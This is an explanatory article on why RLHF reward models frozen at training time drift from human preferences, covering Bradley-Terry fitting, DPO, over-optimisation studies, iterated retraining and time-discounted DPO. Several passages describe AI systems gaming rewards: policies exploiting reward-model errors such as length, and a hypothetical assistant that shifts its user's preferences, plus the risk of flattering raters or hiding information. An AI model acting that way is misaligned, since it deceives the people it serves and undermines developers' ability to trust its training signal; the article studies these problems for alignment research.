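# Why reward models fixed at training time drift from the people they serve, and whether updating them solves it

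## What a reward model records, and how it can become outdated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it mainly on large language models, which produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation. It also ties the chatbot to what certain people preferred at a certain time, and several groups of researchers have argued that this record of preferences goes out of date while the chatbot stays in use. Developers can reply that they keep collecting new judgements, but whether this is enough depends on what has changed since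 the old ones, and so on what exactly the reward model records.

### From comparisons to a policy

A language model trained only on internet text continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides what follows into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. Here "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, means the AI model itself, seen as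 a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

To collect feedback, the developers have the fine-tuned model write two responses to the same prompt, and a rater, often a paid worker with written guidelines, marks the better one. To fit the reward model they need an assumption about how such choices relate to scores. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

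p(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score any text, including text unlike anything a rater has read.

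Raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three early projects. The fitted scores don't show why raters disagree. If 70% of ratings prefer response A to response B, the gap between the two scores is the same whether seven in ten raters always choose A or every rater chooses A seven times in ten.

In the last step the developers train the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model they began with, the reference policy. They look for the policy π that maximises

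average of r(y) over the responses y that π produces − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in this formula is also an average over the policy's own responses, this time of the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability of giving a response and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree, and τ (tau) sets how heavily differences between them are penalized. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

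The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Divide the objective by τ and gather the logarithms, and what remains, apart from a constant, is minus the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. The objective is therefore greatest when π equals that distribution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice, training only approximates this optimum.

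Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Every policy is the best one for some reward function, namely r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler than the full procedure and takes less compute, but it also fixes preferences at training time. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset of comparisons, and DPO stores the record of those comparisons in the policy's own probabilities. A developer who wants to correct that record has no reward model to replace and must train the policy again.

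### Seventy per cent, then forty

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. If τ = 0.1 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A about exp(0.847/0.1) ≈ 4,800 times as often as B. B almost disappears from the output, even though 30% of raters preferred it. This happens because τ = 0.1 raises the raters' 7:3 ratio to the tenth power, whereas τ = 1 would have preserved it.

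If opinion then shifts so that only 40% of people prefer A and 60% prefer B, a frozen reward model, one that has received no new human judgements, still has the gap of 0.85. The policy still chooses A over B 99.98% of the time. A reward model fitted to the new figure would have a gap of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and a policy trained on it from the same starting point would produce B about 58 times as often as A.

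A smaller shift in opinion would have done much less harm. If support for A had fallen from 70% to 60%, retraining would have lowered A's share from 99.98% to 98.3%, a difference that hardly any user would notice. When τ is low, the harm from not updating the reward model depends mostly on whether the majority comes to prefer the other option.

### Five causes of drift

Drift here means the growing gap between a frozen reward model's scores and the current judgement of the people it serves. At least five different things can cause this gap, and new ratings do not reveal all of them.

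*Policy shift* can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Training moves the policy towards responses that raters never compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Suppose the example also includes a response C, which raters would rank below B but the reward model mistakenly scores 0.5 above A. The policy then produces C about 150 times as often as A. That lead of 0.5 decides nearly every output, even though it is smaller than the 0.85 gap between A and B implied by the raters' choices. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, which is where the policy learns to go. All this can happen within a single training run. New ratings reveal the shift well if raters judge what the current policy produces, but more comparisons of A with B would only give the same 70% again. The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels after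 a certain amount of policy training. Collecting them too often wastes some of the labels, while waiting too long leaves room for over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while human approval falls.

In *preference change*, the same people come to judge the same responses differently. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how this happens as people find out what they enjoy, revise their beliefs, reflect, and adapt to what is available. Some people try to change their own tastes, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. New ratings can reveal such a change if raters compare the same responses again. But suppose the developers draw their new pairs from the current policy, which produces A some 4,800 times for each B. Even if it produced nothing else, only about one pair in 2,400 would compare A with B. A round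 of ratings that works well against policy shift could therefore miss a change in preferences almost entirely. Casper and colleagues make a related point, that errors in the reward model become hard to correct once the policy stops generating varied alternatives. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, suggest that labelling many examples in a row may itself shift a rater's preferences, so a difference between two rounds does not prove that the public's preferences have changed.

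*A change in who the users are* can produce the same figures even if no individual's preferences change. If one group chooses A 80% of the time and another 20%, the overall share choosing A falls from 70% to 40% when the first group shrinks from five-sixths of the users to a third. Lambert and colleagues mention a realistic case, a move from mainly English training data to users who write in many languages. Developers cannot detect such a change by collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater. The raters have to resemble the current users, and it is far from certain that they do. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half the raters in one early OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Some of the resulting mismatch will have existed from the start because of how the raters were sampled, and only its later growth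 counts as drift.

*New facts or circumstances* can make a rating outdated even when nobody's wishes have changed. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked about South Africa's president, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The person presumably wanted the correct name and will still want it after Ramaphosa leaves office, but the stored comparison will then favour a wrong one. It will do more harm if the reward model learned to prefer Ramaphosa's name than if it learned to prefer advice to check recent sources, which will not become outdated. New ratings will reflect the change once raters know about it, but they are an indirect way to learn a fact such as who won an election. The old comparisons will also contradict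 the new ones until somebody discounts or removes them.

*Influence* is preference change that the AI system itself causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to increase that satisfaction more than holding her to the diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, so she would give good ratings if asked for new ones. Those ratings would record her satisfaction but not whether the assistant's influence produced it. Establishing that would require knowing how her preferences would have developed without the system, which is the baseline Carroll and colleagues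 use to define influence, or at least comparing her with similar people who never used it.

A system's influence on people can also hide drift. If a system trained on earlier preferences keeps people attached to A, the frozen scores will continue to match their present judgements. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and they doubt that periodic retraining would fix it, because people in that state may ask to stay in it.

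### The staleness argument

These causes support an argument against relying on a frozen reward model. Critics state it in different ways, but the outline is as follows.

1. A reward model records the comparisons that certain people made between certain responses during a certain period.
2. RLHF trains the policy to score well on that record, and can turn modest differences in score into large differences in behaviour.
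3. After that period the policy produces new kinds of response, people's preferences change, the users and the facts change, and the system itself may influence what people want.
4. A frozen reward model takes in none of these changes.
5. Therefore the policy comes to serve people less well, by their own present judgement, the longer the reward model stays frozen.

Carroll and colleagues state the problem most fully. They argue that existing alignment methods model a person's preferences with a single static reward function, and that optimising the version learned at the start entrenches what the person endorsed then, even if they later change their mind for good reasons. Lambert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of the field. RLHF took its optimisation methods from control engineering, where rewards are stable by design, and applied them to human preferences, which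 "constantly drift temporally". They say the field assumes, without stating it, that a reward function remains just as effective a target when preferences shift. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert adds that preferences drift during labelling as well as after it, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

Casper and colleagues list change over time among the reasons a reward function struggles to represent even one person's values, which they class as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. They class problems caused by policy shift as tractable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it reasonable to assume static preferences when people use a system over fairly short periods, but unreasonable for an assistant meant to help the same person for years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also argues that, over such long periods, a system that matches a snapshot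 of someone's preferences may misrepresent the person's longer-term commitments.

The strength of the argument depends partly on whether raters record their own preferences at all, which its premises leave open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, though critics, observe that raters mostly judge by a set standard, such as whether a response is truthful, is harmless or follows the instructions. A standard for good assistance may well outlast any individual's taste. It can still change when a company rewrites its guidelines or when people come to count different things as harmful, but it changes more slowly and visibly than a person's likes do.

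Another question is whether ordinary RLHF holds people to their past preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the frozen initial reward as only "one possible interpretation" of reward modelling. They class standard language model training under objectives that rely on the person's judgement after the fact or treat each step in isolation. This fits how rating works, since raters read a response before judging it. If that classification is right, the more immediate danger is that the policy learns to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information.

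The staleness argument also applies to less of today's training than it would have in 2023. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger process that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Such a check does not depend on anyone's taste. The argument still applies to tone, style, judgement and anything else without a correct answer to check against.

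The conclusion relies on people's present judgement as its standard of success, but a system that has locked people in also meets that standard. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that shapes what they want. Anyone who objects to lock-in therefore also needs a view about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

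The argument also includes no estimate of how fast preferences change, though hardly anyone would deny that they do. In the example, a shift from 70% to 60% barely mattered, but a shift to 40% reversed the right answer. Without measurements, nobody can say which size of shift a reward model faces after a year in use.

### Two replies

A defender of RLHF can accept most of this but argue that the reward model doesn't have to stay fixed. Casper and colleagues themselves write that in practice developers repeat the steps of RLHF or run them at the same time. The defence takes two forms.

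One reply is scheduled retraining. At intervals the developers collect new comparisons from raters, fit the reward model again and train the policy on the result. In the example, the first round after the change of opinion would record 40% for A, and B would take A's place. Outdated scores would then last no longer than the time between rounds, and the method would stay the same. Liu and colleagues say that in supervised fine-tuning, a fixed set of demonstrations does not adapt to evolving preferences without further training. The same is true of a fixed set of comparisons, and on this reply the further training is a running cost, though a substantial one. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, spread over several batches, and reports that buyers throw out much of the first batches while goals and methods settle. For each round the developers must also decide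 who rates, which responses the raters compare, and whether to keep, discount or drop the old comparisons.

The other form is live user feedback, which uses people's reactions to a deployed system as a training signal. Lambert gives two examples of deliberate feedback. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side for the user to choose between, and the public demonstrations of Ai2, a research institute, let users vote up or down. Other signals are by-products of use, and Lambert and colleagues mention time spent on a page, closing a tab, and asking a question again. The case for all these signals is that they come from the people the system serves, so the data reflects changes in the user population without anyone having to recruit new raters. They also arrive continuously, so if users of the example system turned against A, its votes would begin to fall that week, and the developers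 would not have to guess when to ask again.

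## Experiments with a frozen reward model and a changing policy

Policy shift is the easiest cause of drift to study alone, because researchers can replace people with a judge that doesn't change, such as a game score or a large model. They fit a reward model to the judge's assessments and train a policy on that reward model. If the policy's reward-model scores then rise while the judge's assessment falls, changing tastes cannot be the reason.

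### Pong with early feedback only

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with an early form of RLHF. People compared clips one or two seconds long while the reward model and the policy were both being trained. New labels arrived throughout, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training time added roughly the same number of labels.

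The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. One variant used only comparisons gathered at the start of training. A program supplied the labels for these tests, 5,500 per run for Atari and 700 for the robots, by marking the clip with the higher true score as better.

The variant did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy meets new situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. Early clips presumably contain many missed balls and few winning shots. The researchers concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined" with training. The experiment had only three runs per game and the failure appeared only sometimes,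 so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. It does show that a reward model can become outdated within one training run even though the standard behind it stays the same.

### Over-optimisation against a gold model

Unlike a game of Pong, a chatbot's answer has no true score to check against, and asking people to judge answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels, optimised against them and checked the results with the gold model.

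Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged policy writes n responses and they select the one with the highest reward-model score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy using d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that 60,000 candidates give only about 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

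One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised its own score from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. They warn that single prompts are noisy, but the pothole result also suggests that the gold model imitates human judgement imperfectly. The experiments do not measure how far its labels differ from what people want.

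Averaged over many prompts, the gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the gain from optimisation and β the errors that eventually cancel it. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak distance.

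For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance. The curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds close to the starting point. They tested the best-of-n curve more strictly, choosing it using data up to n = 1,000 and then finding that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

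Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it gave no better gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak, but raising the peak takes a better reward model.

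They think β mostly reflects the effect of responses unlike the training data. If longer answers happened to be better in every training pair, a reward model could learn that longer is always better, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any the gold model had judged. Under their assumptions, ordinary noise in the reward model makes the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model predicts, but cannot make it fall.

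Training without a separate reward model does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. It used GPT-4's choices between responses in place of the gold score. A correction for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

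The same curve gives a prediction about retraining. Suppose the developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and fit a new reward model before each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, each step gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. This offsets the losses in the β term and leaves α unchanged, so on this account retraining corrects errors on unfamiliar responses but not ordinary noise. The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high, so ten rounds would bring ten times the gain of one. That is hard to believe, and Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

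### Weekly rounds with human raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which researchers repeatedly updated both the reward model and the policy. They suspected that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because crowdworkers had compared so few very good responses. So they had crowdworkers compare new responses from the best trained policy, added these comparisons to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness. Because RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

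Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained on the earlier data alone. But the newer models had also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two policies with 52 billion parameters each and identical settings. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of responses by the initial model. The other learned from the same total number, about 15,000 each from the initial model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between their responses, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The policy trained on the mixture scored clearly higher.

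The two datasets were the same size, so the advantage came from which comparisons they contained. The weekly rounds don't account for all of it, because a third of the mixture was best-of-n data. Bai and colleagues also say that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved in quality, so the later comparisons may have been better for reasons unrelated to the policy.

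Bai and colleagues also compared the reward model's predictions with the crowdworkers' choices. A lead of one point in the reward model's score should be worth about 174 Elo points, or winning 73% of comparisons. The models improved during training, but their Elo scores fell short of the predictions. They attribute a significant part of the shortfall to policy shift. Even the policies from the weekly rounds shifted, since each one moves away from the newest comparisons as soon as its training starts.

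Predicting the crowdworkers' preferences also became harder as the policies improved. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the initial model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues read this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. If so, a later round needs more comparisons than an early one to teach the reward model as much. Developers have still used repeated rounds in production since then, including for Llama 2 and CharacterFlywheel.

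### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Bai and colleagues used one recipe for their rounds, while *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the judge. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. These models are tiny by current standards, but their size made it practical to run most recipes eight times. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a policy. They varied three parts of the recipe.

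| Choice in each round | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | All rounds pooled; the latest round only; a sample of fixed size from all rounds | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model; average or minimum of all the reward models' scores; a single model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the average and the minimum improved most with larger ones |
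| Policy that training starts from | The original fine-tuned model; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies | The original fine-tuned model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below the initial policy's once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances with every method of combining the data, provided training started from the original fine-tuned model.

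Pooling provided more data as well as fresher data, and by the fourth round it used four times as much as in the first. Wolf and colleagues connect its success to the earlier finding that larger datasets reduce over-optimisation. The recipe that kept only the latest 1,000 comparisons tests freshness more cleanly, because it used no more data than the first round and still prevented the collapse. In this experiment, comparisons of the policy's recent outputs were therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons from before training.

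The gains shrank after about three rounds, because the reward model's average scores had moved close to the gold model's and left less error to correct. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the two models, since a few very high scores can steer training without much affecting the average. In every round, the distributions moved apart again when the policy got far from its starting point, and they did so fastest in the first round. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every recipe.

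The policy each round started from mattered even more for recovery. Policies that continued from the last round's policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered; their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety from prolonged training. Blending did better and improved steadily on average, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover. Starting again from the original fine-tuned model avoided both problems but discarded whatever the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

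This result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that ten rounds bring ten times the gain. That prediction assumes each round starts where the last one ended, an approach that failed here. The comparison isn't exact, because these runs used a fixed-size sample of the data and the policies had already passed their peak, whereas a developer could stop each round earlier. Still, a new reward model evidently does not repair a policy that an old one has damaged, so developers who plan to retrain have good reason to keep the original model.

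There is also no general theoretical guarantee that the rounds will converge. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a stable model from research on predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it, collecting new comparisons from that policy and fitting again gives the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated fitting approaches a stable reward model, but only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model produces a small change in the policy's responses. RLHF generally violates this condition because training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

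### Updating during training, and the limits of more data

Work from 2026 increasingly updates the reward model while the policy trains, rather than between rounds. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) directly compares this approach with freezing the reward model. Its reward model learns to tell the policy's responses apart from demonstrations, which are responses written as examples. With a frozen reward model based on eight features of the text, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments) as the policy exploited length. Refitting the reward model to the policy's recent responses suppressed this growth. Whether refitting also improved quality depended on which features the reward model used.

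*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which used simulated choices as its labels, reports that earlier algorithms that update constantly improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. A small change to how the policy learns prevented this; otherwise, the researchers would have needed a lower learning rate. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

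Some methods try to work without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model so that the reward model can track changes in the policy without full retraining. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses a self-supervised method to improve the reward model on groups of the policy's current responses. The risk is that a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on the same shortcut if nothing outside the loop corrects them, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. If that happens, agreement between the two is not evidence that people would agree.

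The newest of these studies suggests that an initial set of comparisons would have to be very large to make updating the reward model unnecessary, if any set could. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that optimisation could reach grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%.

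Their theory explains why growth is so slow. Suppose the true scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random responses is then, on average, about σ√(2 log m) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others, so the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves a KL divergence of K from its starting point also cannot gain more than σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). If the policy moves further, the comparisons can't support any additional gain and the risk of over-optimisation increases.

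The fit explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, although log M fit that model almost as well as √log M. The general shape also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and never trained a new one. The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their scores. Iterated collection breaks that assumption, because a policy trained on earlier labels generates the next pairs. The slow growth is therefore a limit on a frozen dataset, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

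### Advice that depends on a fixed judge

In all the simulated experiments, the judge is a gold model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Any benefit from retraining must therefore come from correcting the reward model's errors about that judge, especially on responses absent from its training data, and there is good evidence that retraining does this. A reward model that matched the gold model perfectly would never need another comparison, but one that matches people today might, because their judgments can change.

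Some of the practical advice depends on this difference. Pooling all the comparisons worked best in the study by Wolf and colleagues because their old labels were still correct. In the earlier example, support for response A falls from 70% to 40%. If the developers have three rounds of comparisons from before the change and one of the same size from after it, the pooled data shows 62.5% support for A. With τ still at 0.1 and the same reference policy, the retrained policy would produce A about 165 times as often as B. The pooled majority would prefer B only once the developers had seven rounds from after the change. Using only the latest round would put B ahead immediately, but having less data would leave more room for over-optimisation.

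Restarting from the original fine-tuned model may work better if preferences change, because that model still produces B often enough for raters to choose it. Testing these expectations requires a simulated human whose preferences change.

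## Simulations of preferences that change

Developers who retrain after preferences change usually still have the comparisons they collected before the change. In the earlier example, support for response A falls from 70% to 40%. Suppose this happened six months ago, the developers did not notice, and they have 24 months of comparisons, with the same number from each month. Three quarters of the data then predate the change, as in the earlier pooling example, so a policy retrained on all of it would still strongly favour A.

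They could instead give older comparisons less weight. If the new comparisons carry a share w of the total weight, measured support for A is

0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w

and this drops below 50% only when w exceeds two thirds. One simple scheme multiplies a comparison's weight by a factor γ for every month of its age. The last six months then carry a share of (1 − γ⁶)/(1 − γ²⁴), which exceeds two thirds only if γ is below about 0.84. At that discount, all 24 months together weigh about as much as six undiscounted months.

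A gentler discount of 0.9 leaves A ahead by about seven to one. A harsher one of 0.7 puts B ahead by about fourteen to one, but the total weight shrinks to 3.3 months. If the change had happened only one month ago, γ would have to be below a third, which would shrink the total weight to a month and a half. These figures come from an invented example, not a study, but they show why developers can't simply discount as steeply as possible. Steeper discounting reacts faster but leaves less data, and a reward model with less data is easier to over-optimise.

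### A discount built into training

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount of this kind to DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. They call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which scores depend on the date t:

p(A over B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

Only the scores at the present time T matter for the finished model. NS-DPO therefore fits present scores to all the comparisons, but multiplies the loss from a comparison made at time t by γ^(T − t − 1). The newest comparisons keep their full weight, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

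How well this can work depends on how much preferences move. Son and colleagues make no assumption about the path of the change and limit only its total length, which they call the variation budget. If θ_t stands for the parameters of the best policy at time t, the budget B is a limit on the sum of all the steps:

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

One sudden jump in preferences can use up the same budget as a long, slow slide. The error in the fitted parameters has two parts. Learning error comes from finitely many noisy comparisons, and it exists even if preferences never change. Tracking error arises because people made the older comparisons under different preferences. Discounting older comparisons more steeply reduces tracking error but leaves less data to learn from. In their main theorem, the researchers set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d now counts the policy's parameters,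 so a larger budget means a steeper discount.

With that choice, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of order

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences don't change. To halve the limit on the shortfall, a developer then needs four times as much data without drift and sixteen times as much with it.

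Even that slower rate holds only if B stays fixed as n grows. The theorem assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so more data means a longer history. If people change at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n and the limit rises as n^(1/4) instead of falling. The guarantee is therefore useful for a population that changes once and settles down, but not for one that keeps changing. Son and colleagues also assume that B is known, which it would not be in practice, and they prove the theorem only for a simplified class of policies whose scores are linear in fixed features of the text.

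The experiments with NS-DPO are more encouraging. In a small synthetic problem with eight parameters, preferences rotated from one setting to another during the middle third of 100 time steps. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly with any discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value mattered little. A sliding window, which drops old data entirely, did about as well when it covered only the stable final third, but it was more sensitive to the choice of length.

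For language models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model, PairRM, chose the preferred response until step 51, 66 or 81, depending on the run, and another, ArmoRM, chose it from then on and in the test. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. Ordinary DPO did worse as the disagreement grew and the switch came later. NS-DPO, with γ at 0.95, stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. It beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 points in the hardest tests, but the two methods performed about the same when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer.

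The weights explain much of this pattern. After a switch at step 81, only 20% of the data reflect the new judge. A discount of 0.95 raises the share of the weight on those data to about 65%, so they outweigh the older data even when the two judges disagree on every pair.

Another test used survey answers from different countries. The preferences in the first third of the data came from the United States and those in the last third from Germany, Japan or Brazil, with a gradual blend between them. NS-DPO reached accuracies above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. Son and colleagues also tried writing the time step into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, so that the model could learn how answers depend on dates. This made no meaningful difference, possibly because the model was tested at step 101, for which it had seen no examples.

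When preferences stayed constant, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. This suggests that discounting older data does little harm if a developer doesn't know whether preferences have changed. It may do more harm when data is scarcer, because a discount of 0.95 per step over 100 steps removes about four fifths of the data's total weight.

The researchers created every preference change in these tests by swapping one reward model for another or blending the survey answers of two countries, so the tests include no one who actually changed their mind. The results are good evidence that discounting recovers a new majority when there is one, but they don't show how often a new majority forms. In one further set of tests, where the judge switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. The accuracies also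 measure only how well the trained model ranks given pairs of responses, and under policy shift a model that ranks them well may still write responses that the new judge would score poorly.

A discount also treats every cause of drift alike. The plain-language summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of asking how good language models are at mathematics, which has a different right answer in 2025 than in 2020. The facts changed, even if nobody's preferences did. Discounting is more problematic if the AI system itself has influenced what people want, because it adopts the influenced preferences sooner.

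### Assistants that pull their users back

To study influence, a simulation has to let the system act on the people it learns from. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, do this for a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, describe each user with three lists of numbers. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best under present conditions. At every time step the assistant's model moves towards the user:

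new M = M + λ(V − M)

and the user's values respond to several pulls at once:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + pull towards neighbours + random noise

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they concede that the term is unusual and that α could equally be called a type of AI influence. Because M is a running average of the user's earlier values, α always pulls the user back towards those values.

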